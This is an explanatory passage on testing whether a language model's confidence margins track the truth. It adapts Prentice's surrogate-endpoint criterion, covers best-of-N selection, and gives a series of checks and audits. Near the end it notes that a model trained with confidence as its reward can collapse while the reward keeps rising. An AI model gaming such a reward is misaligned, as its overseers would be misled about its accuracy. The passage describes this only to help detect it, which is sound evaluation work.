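Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out what a surrogate must do to replace the true outcome in a comparison of treatments. If the treatments don't differ in their effect on the surrogate, they must not differ in their effect on the outcome either, and the reverse. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome isn't enough for this. His main criterion is

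$$\lambda_T\{t;\,S(t),\,x\} = \lambda_T\{t;\,S(t)\}$$

where $\lambda_T$ is the rate of the true outcome, such as death, at time $t$, $S(t)$ is the history of the surrogate up to then, and $x$ is the treatment. Once we know a patient's surrogate history, learning which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the risk of death. The surrogate must also predict the outcome, since otherwise a change in it would mean nothing.

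Extra heartbeats failed this test in CAST. The drugs reduced the number of extra beats. If the risk of death had depended only on those beats, and fewer beats had meant a lower risk, patients on the drugs should have died less often than patients on placebo. They died more than twice as often, so the drugs must have affected survival in some other way. Prentice had warned that this could happen. A cancer drug can shrink a tumour and still kill patients through its toxicity, in which case tumour size doesn't measure the drug's full effect.

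A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might be a good surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not drugs that lower cholesterol. How much people smoke could help compare educational programmes meant to prevent lung cancer, but it would be useless for testing a pill meant to prevent the disease in smokers.

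#### The same criterion for margins

For a confidence margin, the true outcome is whether the answer is correct, and the "treatment" is whatever we do with the margin. Prentice's criterion then requires that an answer with margin $m$ be as likely to be correct after selection or training as before:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid m,\ \text{after}) = P(\text{correct} \mid m,\ \text{before})$$

Storing the first answer to every question violates the equivalent condition for stability, because a stable answer was right 80% of the time before answers were stored and 73% afterwards.

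Best-of-N selection can also violate the criterion, even though it doesn't change the model. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy questions, 95% of answers are right and 80% have a wide margin. On hard questions, 30% are right and 20% have a wide margin. Suppose also that, within any one question, right and wrong answers are equally likely to have wide margins. The margin then indicates only how hard the question is.

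| | One answer per question | Widest margin of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a wide margin | 50% | 95% |
| Wide-margin answers that are right | 82% | 64% |
| Narrow-margin answers that are right | 43% | 30% |
| All answers that are right | 62.5% | 62.5% |

With ten attempts, most hard questions also produce an answer with a wide margin. The share of answers with wide margins nearly doubles, but overall accuracy doesn't change. The share of wide-margin answers that are right therefore falls well below the earlier 82%.

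### A sequence of checks

A signal tracks truth if it would be lower for a wrong answer, even a stable one. No single test can show that a signal does this, and the checks below are ordered so that each can rule out signals that could pass the earlier ones.

#### Compare wrong answers with each other

We first hold correctness fixed and vary stability by testing whether, among the 1,000 answers, the signal is higher for the 150 stable errors than for the 120 unstable ones. A signal that depends only on correctness should have an AUROC of 0.5 here. For this test, we need an answer key and several disturbed versions of each question.

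In Ok and colleagues' version of this comparison, the margin scored 0.76, so it tracks stability. Such a result applies only to the kind of disturbance tested, because a signal that predicts which answers flip after reordering may not predict which flip after a user objects.

#### Compare stable answers with each other

Next we hold stability fixed and compare right answers with wrong ones. A signal that gives every stable answer 0.9 and every unstable answer 0.5 would have an AUROC of 0.63 over the 1,000 answers, but only 0.5 over the 600 stable right answers and 150 stable wrong ones. A signal that tracks truth would stay above 0.5 on those 750 answers.

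This check requires many stable errors, which can be scarce. Chance alone could move an AUROC of 0.5 by about 0.05 in either direction with 600 right and 150 wrong answers, and by about 0.16 with 60 right and 15 wrong.

A signal can also pass because our measure of stability is too coarse. An answer that flips in one reordering out of ten has a 66% chance of staying the same through four reorderings, in which case we would count it as stable. Its chance of staying the same through twenty is only 12%. If correct answers in the "stable" group tend to be more stable than wrong ones, a signal that tracks only stability will still score above 0.5. Testing more disturbances reduces this problem.

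#### Use questions whose common answer is wrong

A signal that measures only how popular an answer is still predicts correctness well when popular answers are usually right. We can detect this by testing the signal on questions that most people or most other models get wrong, as Koriat did for human confidence. We shouldn't select only questions that the tested model itself got wrong, because there would be no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

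Collections of misleading questions tend to include some with mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions really are misleading and another 20 have a wrong answer in the key. If most respondents "miss" all 120, then one in six of the supposedly misleading questions has a faulty key, so someone must verify the answers. Well-known misleading questions may no longer mislead a model that has often seen them discussed.

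A variant of this check comes close to testing Nozick's condition. We can't make a mathematical truth false, but we can write a question that looks almost the same and has a different answer. In a familiar riddle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. If the question instead says that the bat costs $1, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that answers 5 cents to both questions with equally wide margins is probably repeating the riddle, and its margin doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. This variant works only for differences that someone thinks to test.

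#### Compare answers to the same question

A signal that only tracks difficulty can pass all the checks so far, because some misleading questions are easier than others. To rule this out, we sample several answers to each question, keep the questions that produced both right and wrong answers, and count how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question. Landesberg's results show how much lower a correlation can be when we measure it within questions.

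*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia and colleagues) proposes three related criteria that need no answer key. Confidence should stay the same when the wording of the instructions changes but the answer doesn't (robustness), stay the same across answers with the same meaning (stability), and change when the answer's meaning changes (sensitivity). This sensitivity differs from Nozick's, which concerns a change in what is true.

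Sensitivity is computed from ten sampled answers to a question, grouped by meaning. It is the average difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups, minus the average difference within the largest group. If seven answers are "Paris" with confidence 0.9 and three are "Lyon" with confidence 0.4, the sensitivity is 0.5. If all ten have confidence 0.9, it is zero.

The study tested ten confidence methods on 11 language models and four sets of factual questions. The table gives the averages for five of the methods on one set, PopQA.

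| Source of the confidence value | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| The model's judgment of whether its answer is true | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Classifier that uses the model's internal state after the answer | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Classifier that uses the model's internal state after the question | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

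The last method produces its value before the model writes an answer, so it cannot respond to the answer. Its AUROC is still 0.82, almost the same as that of the pure-difficulty signal in Xia and colleagues' simulation, which also had a sensitivity of zero. Robustness was at least 0.92 for every method on PopQA, but high robustness and stability are easy to get, since even a random signal in the simulation had a stability of 0.72.

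The sensitivity criterion can rule out a signal, but passing it isn't evidence that the signal tracks truth. The measure ignores the direction of the difference, so a signal that gave 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one would have perfect sensitivity and an AUROC of zero. The random signal had a sensitivity of 0.18, about the same as token probabilities on PopQA, although the simulated and real questions aren't directly comparable. The criteria also depend on another model, GPT-4o, to decide which answers mean the same thing.

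Xia and colleagues did not test agreement, because their measures already require repeated samples. They point out that agreement can give two different answers the same score if both are equally common. If five samples are "Paris" and five are "Lyon", agreement gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Comparing a model's right and wrong answers to the same question misses the stable errors that we most want to catch. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, there is no right answer to compare it with, so we have to leave the question out. We could supply the right answer ourselves and calculate the model's confidence in it, but that score may not behave like a score for text that the model wrote.

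#### Recheck each margin after optimisation

All the comparisons so far use answers from before anyone selected or trained on the signal. To test the signal after selection or training, we can use Prentice's criterion. We label a sample of answers from before and after, group them by margin, and compare accuracy within each group. If wide-margin answers were right 82% of the time before and 64% after, we can no longer use the margin as we did.

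To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 80% to 73%, we need about 570 labelled answers with that margin from before and about 570 from after. Finding no significant difference in a smaller sample doesn't show that the criterion holds.

A failure can also be less serious than it looks. If training only doubles a model's logits, a log-probability margin of 2 is equivalent to a margin of 1 before training. The margin still ranks answers as well as it did, so setting a new threshold using new labels would fix the problem. Comparing the AUROC before and after training helps distinguish this case from a real loss of information.

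Satisfying Prentice's equation isn't enough either, because accuracy must also rise with the score. In the earlier three-level example, the equation holds because accuracy at each score stays the same however many answers we sample. Overall accuracy still eventually falls as we sample more, because selection increasingly picks answers with the misleading top score.

This check matters most when we train a model using confidence as the reward, because the model can collapse while its reward keeps rising. We have to repeat the check throughout training, since a margin that still tracks correctness after 100 steps may no longer do so after 1,000.

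#### Audit a random sample of confident answers

Labelled test questions may differ from the questions people ask in practice. The last check is therefore for someone to verify a random sample of the high-margin answers the system has accepted in use, using a method that doesn't depend on the model, such as looking up the original source, running an experiment or checking a proof.

The sample must be random, because reviewers who check only answers that seem suspicious will miss fluent errors and can't estimate how common errors are. In the example, a random audit of 100 of the 750 stable answers would find about 20 errors. If an audit of 100 answers found none, we could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 3%.

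An overall audit can miss a small group with many errors. In the earlier example of a threshold that fails a small group, an audit of 100 accepted answers would include only about seven from that group. If we know which groups matter, we should sample each of them separately.

The audit is also only as accurate as the independent check. A reviewer who misses half the errors will report an error rate of 10% when the true rate is 20%. Using a second language model as the reviewer is cheap, but it may make the same errors as the first. Human experts can make the same errors too, so for factual questions it helps if the reviewer must find the evidence before seeing the model's answer.
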